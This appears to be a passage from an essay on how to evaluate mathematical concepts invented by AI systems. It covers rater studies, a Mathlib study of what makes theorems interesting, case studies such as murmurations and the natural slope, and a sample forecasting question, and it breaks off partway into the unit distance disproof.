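The researchers split each group in half at random and scored the equations separately for each half. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.72 for both the 24 British and the 24 Chinese mathematicians, and 0.70 for British undergraduates. The correlation between the British and Chinese mathematicians' scores was 0.85. For eight proofs, judged by 31 British mathematicians, the correlation between halves was 0.64. So people agree considerably about beauty when they make direct comparisons. They also tended to judge shorter equations more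 beautiful, which supports a link between beauty and simplicity for equations, though counting symbols is a crude measure of simplicity.

Raters should therefore compare definitions in pairs where possible. But a ranking alone can't show that the best definition in a set is any good, so the set still needs definitions from published papers. Raters should also say how well they understood each definition, because a low rating may only mean that the definition was hard to follow. *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?* (Kinnear and Inglis, 2025) found that undergraduates' own estimates of how well they understood a proof were moderately associated with their ratings of its aesthetics.

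Pedro Quaresma and Pierluigi Graziani have asked experts directly what makes a geometry theorem interesting. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024) describes their three-stage plan. Experts would first recall occasions when they had called a theorem interesting and explain why. A second survey would test the characteristics they mentioned on a list of theorems. A third would ask the designers of theorem-generating programs how to produce theorems with those characteristics.

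*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Quaresma and Graziani, 2026) draws on expert ratings of matched pairs and identifies six dimensions: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. The list resembles Hardy's. A concept that a program has just formed can't have historical relevance, so a panel that counts history will favour human definitions over the program's.

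### People and language models rating the same problems

Language models are much cheaper to consult than mathematicians. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language models, including GPT-5, with 63 people who had some university mathematics. Each person rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty, after spending at least a minute on each. Most of the problems were taken or adapted from American school contests.

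Across all 18 problems in the study, the squared correlation between people's average interest ratings and each model's ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. The squared correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.72, so the best models matched the average rating about as well as other people did. But the problems included "What is 28 + 13?" as a check, and raters can easily agree that such a problem is dull.

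The models' ratings differed from people's in other ways:

- **Spread.** The researchers measured how many points, on average, a rating would have to move to turn one set of ratings into another. The answer was 9.5 points for two halves of the human group, 12.4 for people and the closest model, and 16 to 22 for people and the others. Pooling the ratings of four models brought the distance down to about 9.
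- **Difficulty.** The squared correlation between a person's ratings for interest and difficulty averaged 0.47. For reasoning models it was at least 0.9, so their interest ratings may mostly reflect difficulty.
- **Reasons.** At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, 48 contestants rated how much various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, matter to a problem's interest. Their answers covered the full range for every quality. Most models gave only one or two different answers for each quality in 50 attempts.

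The confusion with difficulty is particularly worrying for concepts, since a good one, like the colours of the chessboard, often makes problems easier.

In a final test, three of the models wrote 90 contest problems. The researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 people rated the rest without knowing where they came from. The model that best predicted these ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with them, which could easily be chance. The best correlation for the earlier problems was 0.88 (the square root of 0.78). The low figure may partly reflect the small number of problems and the lack of an obviously dull one. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a model whose ratings match people's on human work will also match them on a machine's output.

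### Inferring interest from mathematicians' choices

People answering a survey may not reveal what they value in practice. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, from November 2026, Silvère Gangloff instead studied which results mathematicians single out in the course of their work. The main data were 237,115 hand-written theorems in Mathlib, which can carry three labels:

- **Marked**: the contributors listed the theorem among the main results in the documentation of its file (3,205 theorems).
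- **Listed**: it appears on one of four lists kept alongside the library, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate course.
- **Named**: its documentation calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems).

The labels overlap very little. For any two of them, at most 10% of the theorems with either label have both.

Gangloff then described each theorem by features that a program can compute, most of them as soon as the theorem is proved. They include the size of the statement, the number of assumptions, how improbable the wording is under a language model, and how different the theorem is from earlier ones. Others describe the proof: its length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, and how evenly it draws on different subfields. A separate group measures how much later results use the theorem. Gangloff's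 model uses each feature as a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so that theorems in subfields with long proofs gain no advantage.

For each group c of people who leave a label, the model gives the theorem x a weighted sum of its features φ₁, …, φₖ:

Interest(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Probability that c selects x = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Interest(x)))

The constant b reflects how often the group selects anything. The weights show what the group favours, and Gangloff splits them into a part shared by all the groups and a deviation for each group.

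To measure how well a score predicts a label, the study uses AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen theorem with the label above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Gangloff compared theorems only within a subfield and always tested the weights on files that had not been used to fit them:

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
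| Proof/statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available before use | **0.783** | **0.833** | **0.830** |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Those features and the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combined features did better than any individual measure, including the proof/statement ratio that some discovery systems use. Two other popular measures did worse than that ratio. Novelty relative to earlier results never scored above 0.57 on its own, and difficulty for an automated prover, tested on 8,539 theorems, scored only 0.53 to 0.56. Adding later use to the features available beforehand raised the score by at most 0.003, so the theorems people single out are fairly predictable as soon as they have proofs.

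These predictions are still too weak to settle individual cases. If a program produced one theorem worth marking and 1,000 ordinary ones, an AUROC of 0.783 means that 217 of the ordinary ones would rank above it on average.

The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. It rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each result, from 0 to 9, without seeing the theorem's name. Gangloff also showed it the proofs for a subset of about 24,000 theorems. With the proofs, it roughly matched the features for marked and named theorems and beat them for listed ones (0.820 against 0.775). Gangloff attributes this lead to what the judge had learned about the canon, the results that people teach, survey and treat as landmarks.

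### What the groups share

To measure how similar the groups' preferences are, Gangloff replaced each group's own weights with the shared ones and calculated how much of the predictive signal remained:

Share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

For marked theorems, this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. These figures cover only what the features can predict, so they don't mean that mathematicians agree 91 to 99% of the time. They are also compatible with the disagreement Inglis and Aberdein found, because the labels mostly record collective decisions, in which individual tastes can cancel out.

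The shared weights give higher scores to theorems that have long proofs relative to their statements, rest on deep chains of earlier results, draw on several subfields and state their assumptions explicitly. They give lower scores to theorems whose wording is improbable under a general language model. This need not contradict Hardy's emphasis on the unexpected, because a famous theorem can be astonishing even if its wording appears many times in the model's training data.

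The features detect at most small differences in what subfields such as algebra and probability value. When Gangloff fitted separate weights for each subfield, they predicted that subfield's choices slightly worse than weights fitted to all subfields together, by 0.010 to 0.026. Separate weights for about 30 categories of research papers didn't help either. These results don't prove that subfields have identical tastes, because separate weights are fitted to less data and the features are coarse.

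Individual taste was easier to find. Gangloff estimated how each of 500 prolific authors deviated from the common weights, once from each half of their papers. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with only 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same category. So authors have stable preferences of their own, but allowing for them raised the AUROC by only 0.008.

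### Beyond Mathlib

Gangloff ran similar tests on 20,144 research papers from 2010 to 2018, with about 384,000 results. Each result was labeled by whether the authors had stated it in their introduction. Features of the statement alone scored 0.529, barely better than guessing, while features of the proof scored 0.626 and the judge scored 0.669. Written proofs rarely list everything they depend on, so some of the best features are unavailable. The comparison is also harder because it is between a paper's main theorem and its other theorems, all of which the authors thought worth stating.

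Two other libraries of computer-checked mathematics, Metamath and HOL Light, gave mixed results. The weights learned on Mathlib predicted which Metamath theorems were on a list of 100 famous ones almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). But they did worse than guessing (an AUROC of 0.416) at predicting which Metamath results have a name other than a person's. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law. They have names without having long proofs or deep chains of earlier results behind them, so not every sign of importance follows the same pattern.

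The study also tested whether the features and the judge could predict which theorems people would later add to Mathlib's lists. Trained on the lists as they stood at four past dates, the features reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge reached 0.85 to 0.89. The added theorems were mostly classical, however, so these scores are little evidence of an ability to recognise new mathematics. A better test was to predict which results in a paper later authors would cite by number. The features and the judge together reached 0.601, while a simpler prediction reached 0.625 using only whether the result was in the introduction and whether it was labelled a theorem or a lemma.

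### Definitions

Mathlib's contributors also list the main definitions in each file, and they have listed 2,735 of the library's 43,306 hand-written definitions. Gangloff computed the same features for definitions, treating the type of object defined as the statement and the defining expression as the proof. The results were very different from those for theorems. The last column gives the average number of ordinary definitions that would rank above a main one if there were 1,000 of them:

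| Predictor | AUROC | Ordinary definitions ranked above a main one |
|---|---|---|
| Features of form, available before use | 0.609 | 391 |
| Later use | 0.677 | 323 |
| Language-model judge | 0.549 | 451 |
| Weights learned on theorems | 0.522 | 478 |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 500 |

Later use had by far the most weight of any feature for definitions, but almost none for theorems once the other features were included. The judge, which had done well on theorems, did little better than guessing on definitions.

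Gangloff also used Mathlib's history to test whether a definition's form predicts how much people will use it. The test covered 7,577 definitions that were in the library by July 2024, and the task was to predict which would later be among the most used 10%. Features of form added nothing to these predictions once the statistical model accounted for how much people already used each definition. They added at most 0.013 to predictions of which definitions' use would grow most, and that gain could be due to chance.

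These results are limited in part because a file's main definition is usually what the file's theorems are about, so some of its measured use comes from the people who introduced it. The history test covered definitions that people may already have been using, and a definition's form could matter more when nobody has used it yet. The judge was an old model, and newer ones may do better. But even a larger related model or a much better set of features would need some sign in the definition of how it will be used, and the features tested here captured very little of that.

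### What follows for a panel

A panel that sees only a bare definition can judge little besides its form. If people can predict no more from form than Gangloff's features did, their ratings, high or low, are not strong evidence of a concept's worth. Experts may see more than a list of features can capture, but none of the studies above asked people to rate new definitions and then checked what became of those definitions.

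The panel should therefore see what the concept can do. The evaluator could attach to the definition the theorems the system proved with the concept, the questions the concept raises and some problems it makes easier. Part of the task then becomes judging theorems, whose appeal is much easier to predict early on. For the refactorable numbers, for instance, the panel would see both the definition and the proof that every odd refactorable number is a square.

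Every definition in the comparison needs the same treatment. Otherwise, the system's concepts could get higher ratings just because someone developed them further. One way to do this is to run the same prover on each definition, with the same computing resources, and show the panel the results. But a concept may look poor because the prover didn't find a way to use it. Raters could therefore mark definitions as worth keeping for now, and judge them again once people have had time to work with them.

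### Choosing between close variants

A program that forms concepts also has to choose between versions that differ only slightly. Gangloff tested this for theorems by having a language model write dull variants of 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out. For example, if the theorem is that a number has an odd number of divisors exactly when it is a square, a specialisation would cover only even numbers, and a weakening would keep only the claim that numbers with an odd number of divisors are squares. The model also wrote generalisations and trivial variants. A prover had to prove each variant, so the choice depended on what people value rather than on truth.

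With the trivial variants removed, Gangloff's features ranked the original first in 62% of cases, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for guessing. But most of the features' success came from a measure of how well the theorem fitted the text before it in the file. That text was written to lead up to the theorem, so it revealed which candidate was the original. Without this measure, and with trivial variants included, the features ranked the original first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing.

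Even that small advantage seems to come from patterns in how the language model wrote the variants. When Gangloff left specialisations out of the training data and also removed the counts of arguments, the features ranked the original above a specialisation only 16% of the time. Training had apparently captured how the other variants differed from the originals, which did not help with a new kind of variant.

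The same problem probably affects definitions. A program that defines the numbers with two, three and four divisors has to rate the primes, which have two, as far more important than the others. The definitions are almost identical, so the difference in importance has to come from what people can prove with them.

### What can distort these judgments

People may single out a theorem for reasons other than its interest. Gangloff points out that people cite and name a well-known author's results more often than equally interesting ones by someone obscure. A theorem is usually named after whoever proved it first, even if a later version is better. Courses include some theorems because they are easy to teach, and authors cite dull technical lemmas because they need them. An interesting result may also go unnoticed if few people read the paper it appears in.

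Gangloff's main defence is that these distortions affect different labels. Fame influences names and citations, and teaching influences lists of course topics, but neither should determine what contributors mark as the main results of a file. A preference that appears in all three labels is therefore unlikely to come from one distortion. This is a reasonable argument for the shared weights, but it does not apply to an evaluator who relies on only one list or one panel.

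Fame can also influence polls. Euler's identity came first in every group that Sa and colleagues tested, and mathematicians have long cited it as an example of beauty. The number of mathematicians' names in an equation's description did not predict its score, but that count doesn't measure the equation's fame. Someone choosing human definitions for a comparison should take little-known ones, because raters may recognise famous ones even under neutral names.

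To test whether a language-model judge was just remembering papers, Gangloff scored 1,418 papers posted after the judge's release. The judge picked out the main results of these papers slightly better than those of older ones (0.702 against 0.674), so it was probably not relying on memory alone. But a judge can learn what canonical mathematics looks like without remembering any particular paper. This could lead it to favour a familiar kind of concept over a new one, which is a serious fault in a judge of invention.

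It is harder to say whether fashion distorts judgments of interest. Gangloff argues that it does not, because an area really does matter more to mathematicians while it is popular. That makes sense if the aim is to predict what today's mathematicians will select. Someone who wants to know whether a concept will still be worth having in twenty years should treat fashion as a distortion and include some raters from outside the area.

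The evidence that knowing the source can change ratings is the most direct, because it comes from a randomised experiment. A brief citation of an admired book can raise pure mathematicians' scores by two points, so learning that a definition came from a famous AI system could plausibly raise or lower them too. An evaluator could easily measure this effect by telling half the raters the true source, giving the other half no source, and reporting the two sets of ratings separately.

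## Following a concept into use

The last check is how people use the concept once it is public. A mathematician who builds a proof on a definition has chosen to spend time on it over other work, and the definition has to work in the proof whether a person or an AI wrote it. Use is therefore the strongest evidence that a concept is worth having, especially as people seem to value definitions mainly for their usefulness. It is also the slowest evidence to arrive, and the concept may change in the meantime.

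### How proofs reshape concepts

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, studied the history of Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid. He thought the key to the formula was "just the invention of the concepts of vertex and edge". René Descartes had come very close to it a century before Euler. He knew that the faces of a solid have 2F + 2V − 4 corners between them, and that this is twice the number of edges. (For a cube, both numbers are 24.) Together these facts give Euler's formula, but Descartes never combined the two facts because he was thinking about angles and faces.

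Mathematicians then found counterexamples to the formula. A picture frame made of four rectangular bars with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F is 0. One proof of the formula removes a face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible for the frame. Lakatos fixed this by making the failed step a condition of the theorem. This produces a new concept, a solid whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed.

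Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, quotes Lakatos's advice to look next for the new concept in the proofs of other theorems. If it turns up in several, it may be of basic importance. Corfield doubts that Lakatos's pattern fits most conceptual change in mathematics, but this step is useful on its own. Theorems about a concept show that people find it worth studying, but its use in proofs of other theorems is better evidence because it shows that the concept helps with questions people already had.

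### Fruitful definitions that look artificial

Tappenden's *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* asks what makes a definition natural and uses the Legendre symbol as its main example. For an odd prime p, the symbol (n/p) is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n leaves the same remainder as some square on division by p, and −1 if it does not. Squares that are not multiples of 7 leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4 on division by 7, so (2/7) = 1 and (3/7) = −1.

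The symbol shortens a famous theorem, the law of quadratic reciprocity. In words, the law says that p is a square on division by q exactly when q is a square on division by p, unless both primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4, in which case exactly one of them is. With the symbol, it takes one line:

(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

Tappenden draws on later mathematics to argue that the symbol does more than hide the separate cases of its definition. He notes that anyone can unify two subjects by defining a concept that covers both, even milkshakes and Saturn. But this symbol respects multiplication, so (6/7) = (2/7) × (3/7) = −1. It is also a special case of the Artin symbol, which is central to a far more general law that covers cubes and higher powers too. Mathematicians reached that law nearly 200 years after Euler's work on the problem. A panel that saw only the three-case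 definition could reasonably have rejected it as a notational trick.

Use can also show that the original definition was the wrong one. For ordinary whole numbers, the usual definition of a prime is equivalent to a second property, that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. The two are not equivalent for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. Among these numbers, 2 has no proper factors, but it divides 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either bracket. Algebraic number theorists gave the name "prime" to the second property because the most important facts about primes depend on it. An evaluator tracing how a machine's definition is used should therefore expect to find altered versions of it.

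### The natural slope of a knot

Three well-known cases show how much of this work machines have done. The first comes from knot theory, where a knot is a closed loop in space. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) began with a human guess that a knot's signature σ, a whole number that comes from algebra, was connected to measurements of the knot from hyperbolic geometry. This is a curved geometry that fits the space around most knots in only one way.

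They trained a neural network to predict the signature from a large set of geometric measurements. It did much better than chance, so some relationship had to exist. They then calculated how sensitive its predictions were to each input, a technique called attribution. Three inputs stood out, and a second network that received only those three was almost as accurate.

The three inputs describe the surface of a tube around the knot. Cut open and laid flat, the surface is a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, runs once around it. With λ drawn as a positive real number, μ is a complex number, and its real and imaginary parts are the other two inputs. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

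slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives examples. The stevedore knot has λ = 3.9279 and μ = 0.7237 + 1.0160i, so its slope is about 1.83, and its signature is 0. A knot with 12 crossings has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8. In both cases the slope differs from twice the signature by less than 3.

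The team first conjectured that the gap is never much larger than the knot's volume, another geometric measurement:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

This is false, although several large datasets supported it. The team's counterexamples come from twisting strands of a knot together. Giving q full twists to three strands that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q. The gap between them therefore grows by about one with each full twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ makes the bound hold for every knot.

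The corrected theorem brings in the injectivity radius, inj(K), which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

Repeated twisting creates such a loop, which makes the right-hand side large enough. The team proved that some constant c works for every hyperbolic knot, and their data suggest that 0.3 may be enough. They also proved a version that drops the injectivity radius and adds a correction for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times.

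The network showed that a relationship existed and where to look for it. People wrote the definition, stated the conjecture, refuted it and proved the theorem. They also applied the slope to a way of building new spaces from knots and to the surfaces a knot can bound in four dimensions. These early applications suggest that the slope is useful, but they come from the people who introduced it. Use by unconnected mathematicians is much harder to find here than in the next case.

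### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by a cubic equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists study one by counting its solutions on division by a prime p, meaning the pairs (x, y) for which both sides leave the same remainder. They record the result as

a_p = p + 1 − (number of solutions + 1)

where the extra 1 stands for a point at infinity. This curve has 16 solutions for p = 11, so a₁₁ = 12 − 17 = −5. Each curve also has a rank, which is 0 if it has finitely many solutions in fractions and larger the more abundant they are. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions on division by primes, which makes a_p negative.

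In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged a_p over many curves of similar complexity, as measured by a number called the conductor. He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, print the averages for conductors from 200 to 400. Some of them are:

| Prime p | 5 | 13 | 29 | 47 | 61 | 79 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average a_p, even rank | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.04 | −1.15 | −1.54 | −0.74 | 0.70 |
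| Average a_p, odd rank | −1.10 | −2.26 | −0.97 | 0.33 | 0.97 | −0.54 | −1.79 |

The averages for odd rank should have stayed negative, but they rise above zero and fall again, while those for even rank do roughly the opposite. The same wave appears for conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 20,000 and 20,000 to 40,000, stretched in proportion to the conductor. Its plot resembles a flock of starlings, so the team called the pattern murmurations.

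Machine learning helped He and colleagues find the wave. A simple model had learned to tell curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1 with 96% precision, using only the values of a_p. Averaging those values within each group was a natural way to see how the groups differed. The wave also appeared in the output of principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, even though the method had no information about ranks. But He and colleagues say the key step was choosing how to represent and average the data. More elaborate tools mostly picked up a pattern that number theorists already knew. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that someone could have spotted murmurations in the data of the 1950s.

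Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, proved the first theorem about the pattern. It concerns modular forms, functions whose coefficients behave much like a_p. Each form has a level, which plays the part of the conductor, and a root number ε of 1 or −1, which for elliptic curves is thought to show whether the rank is even or odd. Zubrilina showed that the average of a_P × ε over forms with levels near X approaches an exact function of y = P/X, where P is a prime. For one standard family, with levels from X to 2X, the function begins

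6.39√y − 11.35y  (for y up to ¼)

It rises to about 0.90 near y = 0.08 and falls to 0.36 at y = 0.25, after which more terms contribute. In the theorem, only the ratio P/X matters, which is why the wave stretches with the level.

Zubrilina's result does not explain the original observation. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but those forms are a very sparse part of her families, and the two sets of averages follow different curves. Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) noted that there was still no theorem or even a heuristic prediction to explain the elliptic curve data. Later work made progress by assuming unproved conjectures or by ordering the elliptic curves differently. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) reports that nobody has yet proved an explicit formula for the wave for elliptic curves.

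### Counting the users of murmurations

He and colleagues cite 15 items of follow-up work. One is a workshop, one a seminar talk, and one a paper by three of the discoverers. The other 12 are papers by other people. Three of these share an author, David Lowry-Duda, who is now writing a paper with two of the discoverers. Excluding those three leaves nine papers by seven groups within four years.

Some of these papers extend Zubrilina's theorem. In *Murmurations of Modular Forms and p-power Coefficients* (2025), Kundu and Müller replaced the coefficients at primes with those at squares of primes and found a wave of the same shape. Kuan and Lesesvre derived murmurations by a different method of proof in *Murmurations using Petersson trace formula* (2025), which makes it less likely that murmurations depend on one technique. Martin looked for variants numerically in *Variations on murmurations*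 (2025). More papers followed in 2026, including *Joint level-weight murmurations* and *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation*.

Nelson, Ross and colleagues (2026) checked the proofs closely in *On murmurations* and found that Zubrilina's argument used a formula that put a factor outside a sum even though the factor changes from term to term. They repaired this and several smaller problems, and credited Zubrilina with the strategy. They also proved one of the later results without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which Zubrilina had not assumed either.

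The concept has changed as mathematicians have used it, much as Lakatos would expect. The discoverers plotted averages over a range of conductors. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland then noticed that the average for a single prime converges to a function of the ratio of the prime to the level. Peter Sarnak turned this into a general definition, the murmuration density. *Murmurations in the depth aspect* (2026) credits the discoverers with the phenomenon, Sarnak with the framework and Zubrilina with the template for computing it.

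This is impressive uptake for a concept only four years old. But most of these papers prove that murmurations exist in another family or describe their shape. Proofs that use murmurations to settle some other question would be stronger evidence, and few have been published so far.

### The Ramanujan Machine and conservative matrix fields

*The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) presents programs that search for formulas for constants such as e and π. They work with continued fractions, which nest one fraction inside another. For example:

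e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …)))

Stopping earlier gives 3, 2.75, 2.7222 and 2.71875, which approach e = 2.71828…. One of the programs lists many continued fractions whose terms follow simple polynomial rules, along with many simple expressions in the constant. It compares the two lists to a few decimal places, then checks any matches to many more. The test is numerical, so each surviving match is only a conjecture.

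The search produced hundreds of formulas for e alone but didn't explain why there were so many. People found an explanation while trying to prove the conjectures, according to *The conservative matrix field* (2023). One step of a continued fraction amounts to multiplying by a 2 × 2 matrix. A conservative matrix field assigns two such matrices to every point (x, y) of a grid, one for moving right and one for moving up. The product of the matrices along a path must depend only on where the path starts and ends.

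*Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (2023) gives the field for e. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, it is

right: (0, x + 1; 1, −(x + y + 1))

up: (−1, x + 1; 1, −(x + y + 2))

Starting at (1, 1), moving right and then up gives

(0, 2; 1, −3) × (−1, 3; 1, −5) = (2, −10; −4, 18)

and moving up and then right gives

(−1, 2; 1, −4) × (0, 2; 1, −4) = (2, −10; −4, 18)

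Different endless paths across the grid produce different formulas, so a single field can account for many formulas that the programs had found separately. The concept also helps explain an older proof. In 1978 Roger Apéry proved that 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. In the field for this number, paths along the axes give roughly the ordinary sum, which converges too slowly to prove this. The diagonal gives the much faster expansion that Apéry used.

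People formed the concept by generalising formulas that the machine supplied, then built a similar matrix field for π. In 2025 the same project published *From Euler to AI*. The paper used language models to collect formulas for π from research papers and derived many of them from a single matrix field. The concept is clearly useful for organising formulas, but all of these uses come from the project that introduced it.

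| | Natural slope | Murmurations | Conservative matrix field |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine contributed | Evidence of a relationship, and three inputs to examine | Accurate predictions of rank, and a wave in the data | Hundreds of unproved formulas |
| Who formed the concept | Mathematicians on the team | The four discoverers, with later refinements by Sutherland and Sarnak | People on the project |
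| Who proved the main results | The same team | Zubrilina and others, for modular forms | People on the project |
| Use by 2026 | Applications by the same team | At least nine papers by seven outside groups | Formulas for e and π, and a new view of Apéry's proof, by the same project |

### From the Birch test to criteria for concepts

At a 2023 meeting in Cambridge, researchers proposed a half-joking test for AI discoveries and named it after the number theorist Bryan Birch. Yang-Hui He explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that a discovery passes if the AI makes it automatically, people can state it as a precise conjecture, and it is hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. In He's judgement, no major AI conjecture has passed. The knot result fails the third condition because the team proved it themselves, and murmurations fail the first because people steered the process.

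The test suits conjectures better than concepts. A good concept often makes proofs easy, so a quick proof by its makers shouldn't count against it. But people defined the natural slope, which weakens the case for calling it a machine invention.

For concepts, an evaluator can replace the third condition with a count of uses. Four things need fixing before the counting starts:

- **Origin.** The system must have written the definition first, according to a complete log. The natural slope, murmurations and conservative matrix fields would all fail here.
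- **Number of papers.** The number should depend on how often mathematicians' own definitions catch on. If 30 of 100 recent definitions from the same field appear in five outside papers within five years, reaching five means little. If only two do, it is a real achievement. Famous AI companies attract attention, so the comparison should include some human definitions that also had a lot of publicity.
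- **Connections.** Papers by the developer's staff and collaborators do not count. The rule needs a date, because a successful concept brings people together. Lowry-Duda was already publishing on murmurations before the joint paper with the discoverers appeared.
- **Kind of use.** The definition must help to prove a mathematical result that doesn't mention the system. Some of the results should also make sense to someone who has never heard of the definition, which is Lakatos's test.

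The five-year period is a compromise. It would have been long enough for murmurations, since Zubrilina's theorem appeared about 18 months after their discovery and was published in a journal in 2025. But it would have been far too short for anyone to see how the Legendre symbol fitted into a general theory.

### A sample forecasting question

Suppose that a developer publishes a definition D on 1 March 2027 and says that its AI system invented it. A forecasting question could read:

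> By 1 March 2032, will at least five papers, by at least three groups unconnected to the developer, use D to prove theorems that do not mention the system, including at least two that do not mention D either?

It needs some rules:

1. The question is void if the log shows that a person suggested D, or if someone finds an equivalent definition from before the system wrote it.
2. An author is connected to the developer if, before 1 March 2027, they had worked for it, taken its money or written a paper with anyone named in the announcement.
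3. A paper uses D if one of its proofs relies on D, on an equivalent definition under another name, or on a revised version that the authors trace to D.
4. A refereed journal must have accepted the paper, and a human author must confirm having chosen to use D.
5. Three specialists, named before the question opens, decide doubtful cases by majority.

The question concerns one definition because, if a developer released 1,000, a few would probably pass even if they were no better than ordinary definitions. A question about whether any would pass could therefore be almost certain to resolve as "yes".

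If we count from 2022, murmurations would probably meet the requirement of five papers by three groups. They would fail the requirement on origin, and perhaps also the requirement of two theorems that don't mention the concept.

### How the question could get the wrong answer

Without the rule about proofs, citations of the announcement could produce a false "yes". The 2026 paper on murmurations by He and colleagues cites the knot paper in *Nature* as an example of a different approach to using AI, but does nothing with the natural slope. It would add as much to a citation count as a paper that used the slope to prove a theorem about knots.

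Publicity can have the same effect. Murmurations have had their own workshop, and the composer Cheryl Frances-Hoad wrote a concerto for saxophone and strings with a movement called *Elliptic murmurations*. A performance in Australia in March 2026 spread the name without adding to the mathematics. Publicity can also encourage short papers that calculate D for one more family of objects. These papers contain real theorems, so they would count towards the five. The requirement for two theorems that do not mention D is there to stop such papers from settling the question by themselves.

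Use by other AI systems is now perhaps the easiest way to get a false "yes". A prover with D in its library could produce thousands of correct theorems that use it overnight, and people could submit some of them as papers. Later models may also use D only because the announcement was in their training data. A human author therefore has to confirm that they chose to use D. Use by an unconnected AI system can still be good evidence, but it should be measured by an ablation that removes D, not by a count of papers.

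A false "no" is also possible. Mathematicians may rename D (refactorable numbers, for example, have several names) or absorb it into a more general concept without mentioning where it came from. Searching by formula and by meaning will catch some of these cases. If a concept is slow to catch on, the only remedy is to check again later, so the judges could agree at the start to repeat the count after ten and twenty years.

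## Whether the AI proofs of 2026 contain new concepts

A correct proof could come from a new concept, a new combination of old ones, or a very long search. The most famous AI proofs are only months old, so it is too early for a full count of who uses their ideas. But mathematicians have published a detailed analysis of one, and the complete code of another is public, so most of the other checks can already begin.

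### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found arrangements in which the number of pairs eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, but he conjectured that none does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

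In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the model's proof, along with comments from each of the nine authors.

Erdős's arrangement treats points as complex numbers. In one form, it consists of all the numbers (a + bi)/D in a large disc, where a and b are integers. Two of them are one unit apart if their difference has length 1, as (3 + 4i)/5 does, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each such number gives a direction in which most points have a partner. The denominator 5 allows 12 directions, and multiplying by similar numbers for other primes gives more:

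(3 + 4i)/5 × (5 + 12i)/13 = (−33 + 56i)/65

Each further prime of this kind triples the number of directions but also makes the grid finer. The primes 5, 13 and 17 give 108 directions and over a million points. The first ten such primes give 236,196 directions, but about 10³⁰ points. The number of directions grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of points.

The OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. Among the numbers a + bi, the prime 5 splits into one pair of factors, 2 + i and 2 − i, and dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. In a larger system, a prime can split into f pairs, where f can be as large as we like. There are (k + 1)^f ways to choose k factors from each pair, with repeats allowed, so the number of directions can grow exponentially with f while the denominator stays the same.

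The simplified proof has three steps:

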